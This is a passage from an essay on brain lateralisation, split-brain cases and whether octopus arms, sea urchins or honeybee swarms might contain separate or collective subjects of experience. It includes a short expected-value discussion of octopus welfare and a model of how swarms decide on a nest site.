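But a normal rate of learning on one side doesn't show that the two sides are separate. To test whether they are, an experimenter has to teach them opposite lessons, as Ronald Myers did with the eyes of his split-brain animals, and compare divided octopuses with intact ones. Even in a divided octopus, the two sides might still be linked through the ring of nerve tissue that joins the arms, which lies outside the brain.

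In 1970, Wells ran detour experiments again, using octopuses whose brains he had divided. Detours are harder to use than touch tests for judging how many minds an animal has, because an octopus can turn its body to look with either eye. If it uses the same eye throughout, it can complete the detour without its two brain halves communicating.

### Why the halves of a brain specialise

In many vertebrates and some insects, the left and right sides of the brain do different things. Rogers argues that this lets a brain do more without being larger, because the two sides don't duplicate each other's work. The right hemisphere tends to respond to predators and anything new, and the left tends to sort familiar kinds of things, such as food.

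The best evidence comes from chicks. Shortly before hatching, a chick lies with its right eye next to the shell and its left eye against its body, so light reaches only the right eye. This makes the chick's vision lateralised. Chicks from eggs kept in the dark hatch without this asymmetry, so researchers can compare the two kinds of brain.

In one experiment, chicks had to find grain among pebbles while the silhouette of a predator moved overhead. Chicks from eggs exposed to light learned to find the grain and noticed the predator sooner. Chicks from eggs kept in the dark didn't learn to tell grain from pebbles, and got worse as the test went on. Rogers also describes marmosets that searched for mealworms near a model predator. Those with stronger hand preferences noticed the predator sooner, but only while they were looking for food. These results suggest that specialisation helps most when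 an animal has to do two things at once, although hand preference is an indirect measure of how a brain works.

Specialisation has disadvantages. Among topminnows, a kind of small fish, strongly lateralised individuals do worse at tasks that require equal attention to both sides. Pheasants with a strong preference for one foot are less likely to survive than those with a weaker preference.

None of this explains why most members of a species often favour the same side, since a chick could divide its attention equally well the other way round. Stefano Ghirlanda and Giorgio Vallortigara used game theory to study this. A fish may be safer if it flees in the same direction as most of its shoal, but predators can learn to expect that direction, which gives an advantage to the few fish that turn the other way. The population can settle at a point where neither group would do better by switching.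 According to Rogers, the majority in real species is usually between 65% and 90%.

If members of a species favor the same side because they live in groups, solitary animals should have less need to share a preference. The eye preferences of octopuses, which mostly live alone, fit this prediction. Giant Australian cuttlefish fight over mates, and most use the left eye when a fight escalates, but the minority that use the right eye win more often.

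### A brain that evolved divided and a brain that surgeons divided

A chick that pecks using one hemisphere and watches for hawks using the other has to stop pecking when a hawk appears. Specialisation is only useful if the animal can settle which side controls the body. Natural selection could therefore have improved coordination between the hemispheres as they became more specialised. Rogers describes signs of this in chicks, where the left hemisphere normally inhibits attacks that the right would otherwise start, and the commissures seem to balance the two sides.

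Unlike a pigeon's hemispheres, a split-brain patient's hemispheres developed with a corpus callosum connecting them. Michael Gazzaniga has proposed that this connection allowed human hemispheres to specialise so much, because one half could give up a skill if it could quickly get the results from the other. Godfrey-Smith cites the idea with interest in *Living On Earth, Online Notes*. If Gazzaniga is right, surgeons cut the connection that the patient's specialised hemispheres had come to rely on.

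The effects of lacking a corpus callosum seem to depend on whether the brain developed without it or lost it later. People born without one often have other difficulties, but most don't show the striking separation found in split-brain patients, and they can usually name an object they are holding in the left hand. Their brains could form other connections from the beginning.

A bird's lack of a corpus callosum, the structure cut in split-brain patients, isn't enough to show that the bird contains two subjects. Schechter's case for two subjects in patients depends on what their hemispheres fail to combine, so the same argument about pigeons would need similar failures. Pigeons fail to combine information in some tasks but succeed in others, and sometimes information fails to pass even between different parts of one eye's visual field.

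The difference also weakens an argument for a single subject. Critics of Schechter say that two agents in one patient ought to get in each other's way more than they do. This argument has some force for patients, who had no time to evolve a solution, but much less for birds, because natural selection would tend to remove conflict between two subjects in one body just as it would improve coordination within one. A pigeon's smooth flight between branches is good evidence that its hemispheres work together, but we would expect them to do so whether the pigeon had one subject or two.

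The split-brain finding that applies best to other animals is that half a brain can perceive, learn and guide sensible behaviour. Human patients, pigeons with one eye covered, dolphins with one hemisphere asleep and octopuses with divided brains all support it in different ways. If half a brain is also enough for experience, one animal could contain two subjects. To show that a bird actually does, researchers would have to find information that its hemispheres persistently fail to combine, even with both eyes open and plenty of time.

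## Does an octopus hold more than one subject of experience?

Half a human brain can support a person's experience, so when surgeons separate the halves, there are at least two good candidates for subjects of experience. Nobody has comparable evidence about an octopus's arm. The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has made the most sustained case that an arm might have a mind and that it might have experiences. These are different claims, since an arm could have a simple mind without experiencing anything.

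### Nine cognitive systems

In 2019 Carls-Diamante argued that an octopus may contain several independent cognitive systems. As Gottlieb and Fischer present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system is cognitive if its parts work together to coordinate sensation and movement.
2. Each octopus arm is such a system.
3. A cognitive system is independent, and not just part of a larger one, if it has clear anatomical boundaries and can do its work without the rest of the animal.
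4. An octopus arm has clear boundaries and keeps working after someone cuts it off.
5. So each arm is an independent cognitive system, and an octopus has nine of them, counting the brain.

Premise 1 sets a low standard. According to Rethink Priorities, Carls-Diamante calls her standard "relaxed" and describes coordinating sensation and movement as the most "rudimentary" form of cognition. An arm meets this standard easily, but we learn less about the arm as a result. For example, the early stages of human vision detect the edges of objects, but nobody thinks those stages have beliefs about edges.

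An arm's circuits may do more than the standard requires. Carls-Diamante describes Frank Grasso's proposal for how an arm could map what it touches. The arm's suckers meet an object in different places and at slightly different times, so their combined activity carries information about the object's layout and the arm's movement. Grasso thinks the arm may store this information for minutes, possibly up to an hour.

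Some people would object that cognition only happens in brains. Carls-Diamante replies with a principle from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that if a process would count as cognitive inside the head, it should also count outside it. Their best-known example is a man with memory loss who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. But on their view, the notebook becomes part of the man's mind and doesn't have a mind of its own. The arms could just as well be part of the octopus's one mind, so the principle supports premise 2 but not the conclusion.

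The test for independence also seems too easy to pass. In a commentary on Jennifer Mather's work, Yoram Gutfreund describes each sucker as having "its own little brain". An octopus with 200 to 300 suckers on each arm has 1,600 to 2,400 in total. A sucker can sense an object and grip it using nearby circuits, so it seems to qualify as a cognitive system, but few people would say that an octopus has 2,000 minds. Carls-Diamante could reply that suckers aren't independent because they affect one another through the arm's nerve cord, but she would then have to explain why the arms, which also affect one another and exchange signals with the brain, still count as separate systems.

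### From a divided nervous system to divided experience

Carls-Diamante (2017), in *The octopus and the unity of consciousness*, asked what an octopus's consciousness would be like if it had any. She assumed that the structure of an animal's consciousness is related to the structure of its nervous system, which she calls the *isomorphism thesis*. Gottlieb and Fischer reconstruct her argument in four steps:

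1. The octopus's nervous system is spread across its brain and its arms.
2. The arms process sensation and movement with a good deal of autonomy.
3. If both of these are true, the circuits in the arms support conscious states that are independent of those the brain supports.
4. So the arms support independent conscious states.

Carls-Diamante concluded more cautiously that an octopus could plausibly lack a unified consciousness, and she left open whether its arms could produce experience.

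Biologists broadly accept the first two premises, so the argument depends on premise 3. Gottlieb and Fischer think it is false as it stands, because a nervous system can process sensation and control movement without any experience. They add that even if the conclusion were true, it wouldn't establish separate subjects. In people, different brain areas help produce experiences of sight and smell, but the same person sees and smells the coffee.

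Van Woerkum (2019), in *Distributed Nervous System, Disunified Consciousness?*, argues that the structure of an animal's nervous system doesn't directly tell us how its consciousness is organised, and that we also need to know how the whole organism brings sensation and movement together. Similarly, Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, think we can understand what a cephalopod experiences only by studying how its body, senses and nervous system let it deal with its surroundings.

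This is a good objection to the isomorphism thesis, because a spread-out nervous system is not enough for divided experience. But van Woerkum's alternative also needs a further premise, since coordinated action is not enough for unified experience. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs constantly adjust to each other without their experiences merging.

In her 2022 paper, Carls-Diamante offers a reason why an octopus arm might have evolved experiences, based on the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella's proposal that conscious states help settle conflicts over the muscles that move the skeleton. Someone carrying a dish that is too hot feels both the urge to drop it and the wish to get it to the table, but can't do both. An octopus has no skeleton, but its arms also have to avoid getting in each other's way, so Carls-Diamante thinks the same principle might apply.

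If experience helps to resolve conflicts between actions, an octopus seems more likely to hold one subject than nine (one for the brain and one for each arm). A conflict between two arms, or between an arm and the brain, needs a process that takes account of both sides, and a separate experience in each arm wouldn't provide one. A conflict within one arm, such as when two objects attract the same suckers, might be resolved by experience in that arm, but the suckers may just respond to the stronger stimulus.

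Carls-Diamante suggests that each octopus arm may generate its own field of experience, but she doesn't claim that an ordinary octopus has nine subjects. In an intact animal, she suggests, the eight fields may merge with one another and then with the brain's. If so, an arm would have a separate experience only after it was removed. The many-subjects view is about normal adult octopuses, so it would be false on this version of her proposal.

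### What an octopus can combine

Mather argues for unity in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, where she considers three things that might divide an octopus's mind: the differences between its left and right sides, the arms' control over themselves, and its senses, which can compete as well as combine. Carls-Diamante accepts that evidence for unity is accumulating, citing Mather's report that octopuses can use one eye to do a task they learned with the other, although less accurately.

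Octopuses also seem to use information from their arms when they choose how to get food. According to a 2022 paper by Mather, an octopus that has caught a clam first tests how hard it is to pull open. If the clam resists strongly, the octopus drills through the shell and poisons it. The arms pull but the mouthparts drill, so some result of the arms' effort must affect the choice of method. When a sea anemone on a hermit crab's shell stings an octopus, presumably on an arm, the octopus may try to blow the anemone off with a jet of water from its body.

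This is evidence of access unity between the arms and the rest of the animal, and it counts against the view that an octopus has nine minds that share no information. But it doesn't rule out more than one subject of experience, because signals from an arm could inform the brain whether or not the arm also felt something.

An octopus comes closest to showing a split-brain patient's failures when it handles objects of different weights. Its arm has to adjust to a heavy object, but the animal apparently can't learn to choose objects by weight. Schechter's argument that a split-brain patient has two subjects starts from experiences in both hemispheres that the patient can't combine. To make the same argument about an octopus, we would have to know that the arm experiences the weight and doesn't just adjust to it unconsciously, like a human reflex.

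### Counting by finding a match

If one animal can contain several subjects, we can't count subjects by counting animals. Gottlieb and Fischer compare two other ways to count them. One, which they call the *duplication strategy*, comes from Schechter's work on split-brain patients. It relies on the principle that if one thing is enough to produce experience, anything internally identical to it is enough too.

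To apply this to split-brain patients, let *X* be a conscious person who has recently had the left hemisphere surgically removed. Let *Y* be a split-brain patient's body except for the left hemisphere. *Y* matches *X*, so *Y* is also sufficient for experience. The same reasoning applies to the patient's body without the right hemisphere. The patient therefore has two physical sources of experience, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require a theory of what consciousness is.

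This doesn't yet show that there are two subjects. An ordinary person's body would also match *X* if we left out the left hemisphere, and nobody infers from this alone that an ordinary person is two people. Schechter recognises that two hemispheres might interact so closely that they belong to one subject. She therefore also needs evidence that the patient can't combine information from the two sides, and the disputed premise that experiences are unified only if the person can use them together.

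The principle also leaves open what has the experience. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that someone who believes in souls could accept the principle and hold that every living human being comes with a soul, which has the experiences. They therefore use the neutral word "locus" for the physical source of an experience.

The strategy fails at the first step for an octopus's arm, because we know of no conscious thing that matches an arm exactly and could take the place of *X*. The nearest human comparison is probably a spinal cord cut off from the brain, but it is far from an exact match, and few scientists believe it is conscious. Looking for an octopus that stayed conscious after losing its brain wouldn't help either. We would have to judge whether it was conscious from what its arms did, and whether that kind of behaviour shows consciousness is already in dispute.

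### Counting minds first

Gottlieb and Fischer's other method, the *mind-first strategy*, is to count minds first and then determine which of them are conscious. We can apply it to an octopus, but it requires more assumptions. We have to decide what makes a process mental, what makes two mental states belong to the same mind, and what makes a mental state conscious. We also have to assume that minds can exist without consciousness, or there would be no reason to ask about consciousness separately.

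The number of subjects in an octopus depends partly on what makes two minds distinct, and philosophers disagree about that. Carls-Diamante distinguishes minds by their functional autonomy, while Schechter distinguishes them by how their states interact. She argues that states of one mind can affect each other directly, but states of different minds can do so only through actions and the senses.

Some effects are indirect even within one mind. If you want a beer, believing there is one in the fridge can lead you to see it, but only by getting you to walk over and look inside. Expecting to see a dog, by contrast, can directly change how a blurred shape looks to you. Two people talking affect each other's minds only indirectly, because one has to speak and the other has to listen.

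By Schechter's test, an octopus's brain and arms don't look like separate minds. An octopus can use what it sees to guide one arm through a maze. The information travels through nerves, so the brain doesn't have to push the arm or signal to it from outside. Gottlieb and Fischer take this as evidence that the brain and arm interact directly.

The evidence isn't decisive, because the test sets no minimum for how much information a nerve has to carry. Suppose engineers linked two people's brains with a thin cable, so that one person could make the other's arm start to reach. The signal would be direct, because nobody would speak or listen, but we would probably still count two people. Only about 4,000 fibres run from an octopus's brain to each arm, and the commands they carry seem to be quite general. Someone who believed an octopus has nine minds could say that the brain's signals to the arms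 are more like the signals in that cable than like an expectation changing what you see.

### From severed arms to attached ones

Most of the evidence for the arms' independence comes from arms that scientists have cut off or disconnected from the brain. To apply it to intact octopuses, we need to assume that if an arm would have its own mind after amputation, it already has one while attached.

Gottlieb and Fischer compare this to arguing that an ordinary person contains two subjects because surgery could produce two. Some people believe that everyone contains two subjects, but the possibility of surgery is a poor reason to believe it. A drop of water can be split into two, but that doesn't mean it was two drops all along. Similarly, cutting off an octopus's arms might create new minds. Gottlieb and Fischer suggest this could be like an amoeba dividing, where one organism stops existing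 and two others begin.

A defender of nine minds could answer that amputation adds no circuits to the arm, so if the arm's circuits can support a mind afterwards, they must have been able to support one before. This argument is stronger than the comparison with water suggests. But what a circuit does depends on the signals it receives as well as on how it is built, and amputation changes those signals.

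Some evidence suggests that severing an arm changes its behaviour. Carls-Diamante reports that the suckers of a severed arm grip whatever touches them for up to three hours, and more strongly than an intact octopus's suckers usually do. The brain presumably restrains the suckers in an attached arm. If so, a severed arm shows what the arm does without that restraint rather than what it normally does.

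According to Gottlieb and Fischer, Schechter holds that two systems count as separate minds only if they are complex enough to work in each other's absence and autonomous enough in each other's presence. Amputation can test only the first requirement. To test the second, researchers could record from the nerve cord of an attached arm while the octopus explored, and measure how well signals from the brain predicted what the arm did next. If they predicted very little, that would be better evidence of the arm's independence than any behavior of a severed arm.

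Carls-Diamante seems to see the difficulty, since she wrote in 2019 that it is reasonable to think the octopus's several systems are "subsumed" under the brain's when the animal is intact. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that a subsumed system may not be autonomous enough to count as a mind of its own.

### Whether an arm's mind would be conscious

Even if an octopus's arms have minds, we couldn't infer that they are conscious from the clever things they do, because unconscious perception can influence quite complicated choices in people. John Marshall and Peter Halligan reported the best-known example in 1988. Their patient, P.S., preferred a house without flames to one with flames, although she hadn't consciously seen the flames. Some philosophers now argue that unconscious perceptions like hers can not only influence a choice but also give a person a good reason for it.

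One patient is limited evidence. In 1990 Edoardo Bisiach and a colleague reported that some patients with the same condition preferred the burning house. Unseen flames may influence people's choices without always making those choices more sensible.

P.S. was a conscious person who had some unconscious perceptions, so her case doesn't show that something could perceive and choose without ever being conscious. Gottlieb and Fischer think it is reasonable to infer further that this is possible. But the case is enough to show that an octopus arm isn't necessarily conscious just because it responds sensibly to what it touches.

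#### Verdicts from theories of consciousness

We could instead apply a theory developed for people to octopus arms. Global workspace theories, for example, tie consciousness to the wide broadcast of information. Mather has suggested that octopuses have something like a workspace, because they can learn from visual and tactile cues and coordinate the two. But a workspace in the brain would make only the octopus conscious, so an arm would need its own workspace to be a subject. As Gottlieb and Fischer put it, if your mental states somehow got into my workspace, that wouldn't make you conscious of them.

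According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the creature is aware of being in it, for instance by having a simple thought about it. These theories seem demanding for any animal, although their supporters say the thoughts can be very basic. To feel a crab consciously, an arm would have to represent its own sensing as well as the crab, and there is no evidence that an arm does this.

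Supporters of integrated information theory accept that very simple systems can be conscious, but the theory counts an octopus's arm as a subject only if the arm's φ, a measure of integration, is a local maximum. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an arm's φ is 6. If the φ of the whole nervous system is 10, the whole is a subject and the arm isn't. If the φ of the whole is 5, the arm can be a subject. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real octopus.

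On this theory, an arm might become conscious as soon as it was severed, even if its wiring stayed the same, because it would no longer belong to a larger system with a higher φ. So at least one serious theory allows that a severed arm could be conscious when an attached arm is not, a possibility that the argument from amputation overlooks.

#### Looking for signs of consciousness

Jonathan Birch has proposed a way of studying animals without choosing among these theories. He assumes only that conscious perception makes certain abilities easier, and looks for those abilities occurring together. One is *rapid reversal learning*, in which an animal learns that one option brings food, then quickly learns that the other now does instead. Another is *trace conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another after a gap in time.

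Whole octopuses seem capable of rapid reversal learning, but there is no evidence that single arms are. How much this counts against arm-based consciousness depends on how thoroughly arms have been tested. An isolated arm survives for only a few hours, which leaves little time to train it. A fairer test would use a living arm that is still attached to the animal but disconnected from the brain. If such an arm learned a rule and then its reverse, the case for arm-based consciousness would be much stronger.

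### Pain in an arm

When Rowell pricked a severed octopus arm with a pin, the skin flinched and the arm moved away. The arm also bent so that its suckers were likely to touch whatever had pricked it. This looks like what an animal in pain would do, so it might seem to be evidence that the arm has experiences of its own.

But people can react this way without feeling pain. After a complete spinal injury, a leg may still pull away from a pin. Rethink Priorities adds that people in a vegetative state may yell or grimace when something injures them. People with *pain asymbolia* say that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. So a withdrawing octopus arm might feel nothing, or it might conceivably have a sensation that it doesn't mind.

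In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published stronger evidence that whole octopuses feel pain. When she injected acetic acid into an arm of pygmy octopuses, they groomed the spot, and they stopped when she gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They also preferred a chamber where they had received lidocaine to one where they had received the acid.

A reflex could explain the grooming, but the choice of chamber is harder to explain that way. The octopus had to connect how it had felt with where it had been, and to act on that later. If the octopus recognised the chambers by sight, the arm couldn't have made the choice, because the arm has no eyes. Crook argues that the brain, rather than the arm, processes information about the injury. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that the octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm feeling any.

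Crook's experiment makes it more likely that an octopus has one subject that can suffer, but it gives little evidence about whether there is a second. If the injured arm had also felt pain of its own, the lidocaine would have relieved that pain too, and the octopus would presumably have chosen the same chamber. An experimenter would have to test the arm without the brain's help to find out whether it feels anything.

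Some scientists doubt that an octopus has even one subject of pain. *Designing Brains for Pain*, published three years before Crook's study, argues that molluscs can't feel pain because their nervous systems can't carry out the required computations. The argument depends on a particular theory of which computations are necessary. Crook's octopuses behaved much as we would expect an animal in pain to behave, which doesn't refute the theory but gives us a reason to be less confident in it.

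### One, two, nine or a changing number

Most of the evidence fits a single subject. An octopus can combine what it sees with what its arms feel, and nobody has found a sign of consciousness in an arm that a reflex couldn't explain. Gottlieb also assumes one subject per animal unless good evidence suggests otherwise.

In *A community of minds*, Schwartz (2019) challenges the assumption that an animal has only one mind. He thinks the octopus's brain and complex behaviour oblige us to consider whether it might have several. The challenge is fair, because the assumption comes mostly from familiar animals with more centralised nervous systems and is less secure for an animal built so differently. Giving it up wouldn't make nine minds likely, but we would then need evidence for one mind, just as we would for any other number.

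If an octopus has two brains, as Grasso proposes, it may also have two subjects, one in the central brain and one in the network that joins the arms. This view has an advantage over positing nine subjects, one in the brain and one in each arm, because it doesn't treat the arms as isolated from each other. The ring of nerve tissue at their base could combine information from all eight. Gottlieb and Fischer compare the brain and the arm network to two connected routers, and think the arm network might conceivably have its own global workspace if it combined information in the right way before any of it reached the brain.

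In 2019, Godfrey-Smith thought the arm network might be large enough to be a second self but isn't integrated enough. The anatomy of the nerve ring connecting the arms can't settle the matter, because a connection that helps neighbouring arms coordinate may still be too weak to make them one subject. It would help to know whether an arm could use what a distant arm had learned while both were cut off from the brain.

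An octopus would have nine subjects only if its arms were complex enough internally to have experiences but too weakly connected to share them. Gottlieb and Fischer note, though, that some philosophers believe experiences can be unified even when they belong to different subjects. On that view, the ring could unify the arms' experiences and still leave eight subjects in the arms, which Gottlieb and Fischer admit is hard to imagine.

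Godfrey-Smith has also suggested that the number of subjects might change. In 2010 he told the Harvard Gazette that some observations suggested an octopus could have a distributed mind. In 2019 he proposed that an octopus has a single subject, which takes in more or less of the body as the animal's attention changes. In *Metazoa* (2020) he described a different possibility, which Gottlieb and Fischer summarise as one subject while the brain is controlling the arms and two when it isn't, with all the arms together making up the second. The animal could switch quickly between these states.

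Godfrey-Smith's idea differs from Bayne's account of split-brain patients, in which a single stream of consciousness moves from one hemisphere to the other. It is closer to the view that a patient has two streams only during experiments. That view may fit an octopus better than a patient, since an octopus's brain might actually send the arms fewer signals when it leaves them to explore. But we would still need to know why fewer signals should produce a new subject, and what happens to that subject when the brain takes over again.

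Godfrey-Smith allows that the two subjects may share some feelings. According to Rethink Priorities, he thinks a single pain might belong to both. This is a version of the partial unity that Lockwood suggested for split-brain patients, and in both cases it is hard to say what such an experience would be like.

It isn't clear which of these ideas Godfrey-Smith prefers. Gottlieb and Fischer say he ultimately thinks an octopus is unlikely to contain two subjects or nine, but they cite his 2019 commentary, which came out before *Metazoa*. It would be safer to treat the idea that the number of subjects changes as a possibility he takes seriously than as a view he has adopted or abandoned.

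### What a small chance is worth

The number of subjects in an octopus could matter to people deciding how to help animals. If an octopus contained nine subjects that could all suffer, harming it might be nine times as bad as it seems. Gottlieb considered this for Rethink Priorities, which was comparing how much good money could do for different species. He assumed that only pleasant or unpleasant conscious states can make a life go better or worse, so he was interested in *welfare subjects*, subjects that can have such states.

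Gottlieb gives his conclusions as *credences*, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. His credence that split-brain patients contain more than one subject is at most 0.1. His credence is 0.025 that an octopus normally contains up to nine welfare subjects, and 0.035 that it does so only in rare circumstances, such as after losing all its arms.

These are one philosopher's judgements and not measurements. The figure for nine subjects has to cover several uncertain steps, because the arms would need to have minds, the minds would need to be conscious, and the conscious states would need to be pleasant or unpleasant. To illustrate, suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the arms have minds, a 20% chance that they are conscious if they do, and a 50% chance that they can suffer or enjoy anything if they are conscious. Multiplying these gives

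0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025

Gottlieb's figure of 0.025 for the octopus seems, if anything, too high. He thinks there is some evidence that the arms have minds but none that they are conscious. The figure is also a quarter of his highest figure for split-brain patients, although we have far better evidence that half a human brain can support experience.

Even so small a chance affects the expected number of subjects, which is an average weighted by probability. If there is a 0.025 chance of nine subjects and otherwise there is one, the expected number is

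0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 9 = 1.2

The figure of 1.2 subjects is an average across the possibilities, not a count for any one octopus. It means that someone who wanted to do the most good on average might treat a harm to an octopus as 20% more serious than they otherwise would. If the chance of nine subjects rather than one is *p*, the expected number is 1 + 8*p*, which reaches two when *p* is 12.5%.

The sum gives every subject the same weight. But an arm would probably have a much narrower range of feelings than a whole animal, and even Carls-Diamante thinks that its experiences would be quite limited. Let *w* be how much an arm can suffer or enjoy, as a fraction of what the brain-based subject can. The expected total, measured in brain-based subjects, is then

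1 + 8*pw*

If *w* is 1, this gives 1.2 again. If *w* is 0.1, meaning an arm can feel only a tenth as much as the brain-based subject, it gives 1.02, so the extra subjects make almost no difference.

The sum is also correct only if a harm affects all nine possible subjects. Killing an octopus might do that, but injuring one arm might hurt only that arm and the brain-based subject. The total would then be 1 + *pw*, which is 1.025 even if the arm can feel as much as the brain-based subject. The sum also requires that any feelings in the arms add to those of the brain-based subject. If some of the octopus's pain belonged to its arms instead of its brain, there would be more subjects but not necessarily more suffering.

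Gottlieb distinguishes normal from rare circumstances and counts the times when the brain isn't controlling the arms as rare. But if octopuses often let their arms explore by themselves, these times may be an ordinary part of the day. Godfrey-Smith proposes that the number of subjects changes, but there would be only two at those times, so a credence of 0.035 would add at most 0.035 to the expected number.

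Somebody who rejected Gottlieb's view of welfare might reach a higher figure. Gottlieb and Fischer mention that a few philosophers think having a mind could be enough for a creature to matter morally, even if it never feels anything. On that view, we would only need to ask whether the arms have minds, which is the question with the least bad evidence. But we would then have to decide how low to set the standard for a mind, and if a single sucker could meet it, we would have 2,000 subjects to consider in every octopus.

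## Sea urchins, insect colonies and imagined group minds

An octopus has a brain that can direct its arms, and a split-brain patient had a connected brain before surgery. A sea urchin has no brain, and no bee is in charge of a swarm, so it is much less clear what we could learn about urchins or swarms from either human model.

### Sea urchins

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll wrote that when a dog runs, it moves its legs, but when a sea urchin runs, its legs move the urchin. He called the urchin a "reflex republic". It has spines, soft tube feet for climbing and four kinds of tiny pincers, and he thought each of these responded by itself to whatever touched it. When a starfish attacks, its chemicals make the urchin's spines move apart and the urchin's venomous pincers bite the starfish's feet.

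The pincers don't bite the urchin's own tube feet, which von Uexküll attributed to a substance in the skin that blocks the reflex. Octopus skin works much the same way, but an octopus's brain seems able to override the protection.

Futility Closet's *Getting Around* (2021) reproduces Konrad Lorenz's account of an experiment by von Uexküll. Von Uexküll broke a sea urchin in half, sandpapered the inside of the shell to remove the nerves, and clipped the halves back together. The spines still moved in coordination, and the urchin still fled from a starfish. Lorenz described the effect as a panic spreading among the spines.

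Lorenz was probably wrong that the sandpaper had removed the whole nervous system, because urchins also have a net of nerves in the skin outside the shell. But the break must have interrupted that net too, so if the spines coordinated across the break, each moving spine may have set off the next by touching it. This would resemble cross-cueing in split-brain patients.

Tube feet can also coordinate through the body. *Sea star inspired crawling and bouncing* (2019) describes a mathematical model of a sea star, a relative of the urchin, in which the feet share a direction signal but exchange no information about what each is doing. Because the feet are attached to the same body, when some push, they move the body and change the position of the others. According to *Learning to crawl* (2025), such models show that this mechanical connection can be enough to coordinate the feet once they have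 a direction.

The models don't explain where the direction comes from. *A model of decentralized vision in the sea urchin Diadema africanum* reports that this long-spined urchin moves towards dark objects, although it has no eyes. Its vision is too coarse to resolve anything much narrower than 30 degrees, about three times the width of a fist at arm's length. Signals from all around the body might combine in the ring of nerve tissue around the mouth. *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* describes a similar ring in brittle stars, which are related to urchins, and finds no apparent hierarchy between the ring and the nerve cords that join it.

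The urchin's movement would be a simple kind of delegation if the ring chose a direction and left the stepping to the feet. But the direction may just be the net result of what is happening on every side of the animal, as a crowd leaving a stadium can drift towards the emptier exit without anybody choosing it for the group. In that case, calling the movement "delegation" would wrongly suggest that something in the urchin had a goal and gave the feet the job of reaching it.

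Paganos, Ullrich-Lüter and colleagues (2025), in *Single-nucleus profiling highlights the all-brain echinoderm nervous system*, studied the cells of urchins that had passed the larval stage and concluded that the body is "predominantly head-like", with an "all-brain" organisation. This is a good reason to think that von Uexküll underestimated the urchin's nervous system, but not that one part of it commands the rest. The Museum für Naturkunde Berlin, in its announcement of the study, still counts urchins among animals without a centralised brain.

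### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

In spring, a queen honeybee leaves the hive with several thousand workers. They cluster nearby for a few days while several hundred of the oldest bees, the scouts, look for a nest site. A scout that finds a good one returns and performs a *waggle dance*, which recruits other scouts to visit the site. Scouts dance more for better sites. The swarm chooses a site when enough scouts support it, and the queen takes no part in the choice.

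Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) found in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* that scouts also interrupt each other's dances. A scout gives a *stop signal* by butting a dancer with her head and vibrating for a fraction of a second. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but the effects accumulate. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received stop signals, and these bees quit dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began.

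To find out which scouts were stopping which others, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes. They offered each swarm two identical boxes and marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the rival box and 24 from scouts that had visited the same box as the dancer. Once a swarm had chosen, scouts stopped dancers for both boxes about equally, which probably helped gather the swarm for the flight.

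Two other swarms had only one box to consider. Before they settled on it, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. This supports the view that bees supporting one site use the signals mainly to hold back bees supporting another.

A simple model shows why this helps. Suppose two sites, *A* and *B*, are equally good. Let *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ be the shares of scouts committed to each, and let *u* be the share that is uncommitted. In a model that Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, use for such decisions, support for *A* changes at the rate

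d*x*ₐ/d*t* = *γu* − *αx*ₐ + *ρux*ₐ − *βx*ₐ*x*ᵦ

The four terms stand for scouts that discover the site themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts recruited by dancing and scouts put off by stop signals. The equation for *B* is the same with the two sites swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

d(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ)/d*t* = (*ρu* − *α*)(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ)

So a small lead grows if *ρu* is greater than *α* and shrinks if *ρu* is less. The stop signals cancel out because they remove equal numbers of scouts from each side. They still matter because those scouts become uncommitted, which increases *u*, and the side that is slightly ahead recruits more of them. Without enough stop signals, the swarm stays evenly divided.

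Seeley and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own models. A swarm stays deadlocked between equally good sites if the rate of stop signals is below a critical level, and settles on one at random if the rate is above it. A deadlocked swarm might never leave, or might split up in the air.

The researchers point out that some models of decision-making in primate brains work the same way. In these models, groups of neurons accumulate evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold.

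### Human laws in a simulated swarm

Reina and colleagues asked whether their model would also follow laws that psychologists first found in people. One is Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference someone can detect is a constant fraction of the quantities compared. If *v̄* is the average quality of two nest sites and Δ*v* is the smallest difference a swarm can detect, then

Δ*v* / *v̄* = *w*

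where *w* is constant. For example, a swarm that needed a difference of 1 to choose correctly between sites averaging 10 would need a difference of 2 between sites averaging 20. The simulated swarms fitted this law. They also fitted Piéron's law, since they chose faster when the sites were better.

The third result is less impressive. According to the Hick-Hyman law, people take longer to respond when they have more options. In the classic experiments, response time rises with the logarithm of the number of options, but in the simulated swarms it rose exponentially. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement because they let the amount of information to process grow exponentially too.

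Nobody has yet shown that real honeybee swarms follow these laws. Reina and colleagues mention one study that looked for Weber's law in house-hunting rock ants and didn't find it. They suggest that ants may be under less pressure to choose well the first time, because a colony that splits between two nests can reunite later.

If real swarms did follow the laws, we would learn that very different systems behave alike when they choose by letting noisy signals compete. We wouldn't learn whether a swarm feels anything. Weber's law also holds for slime moulds and other single-celled organisms, and other researchers have shown that very simple accumulators of evidence always fit Piéron's law. Besides, it was a computer simulation that fitted the laws in this study, and nobody thinks the simulation felt anything.

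### Could a country be conscious?

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam defended the view that mental states are defined by what they do. To avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature, he stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain can be made of parts that can also feel pain. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, objects that Putnam gave no good reason for this rule.

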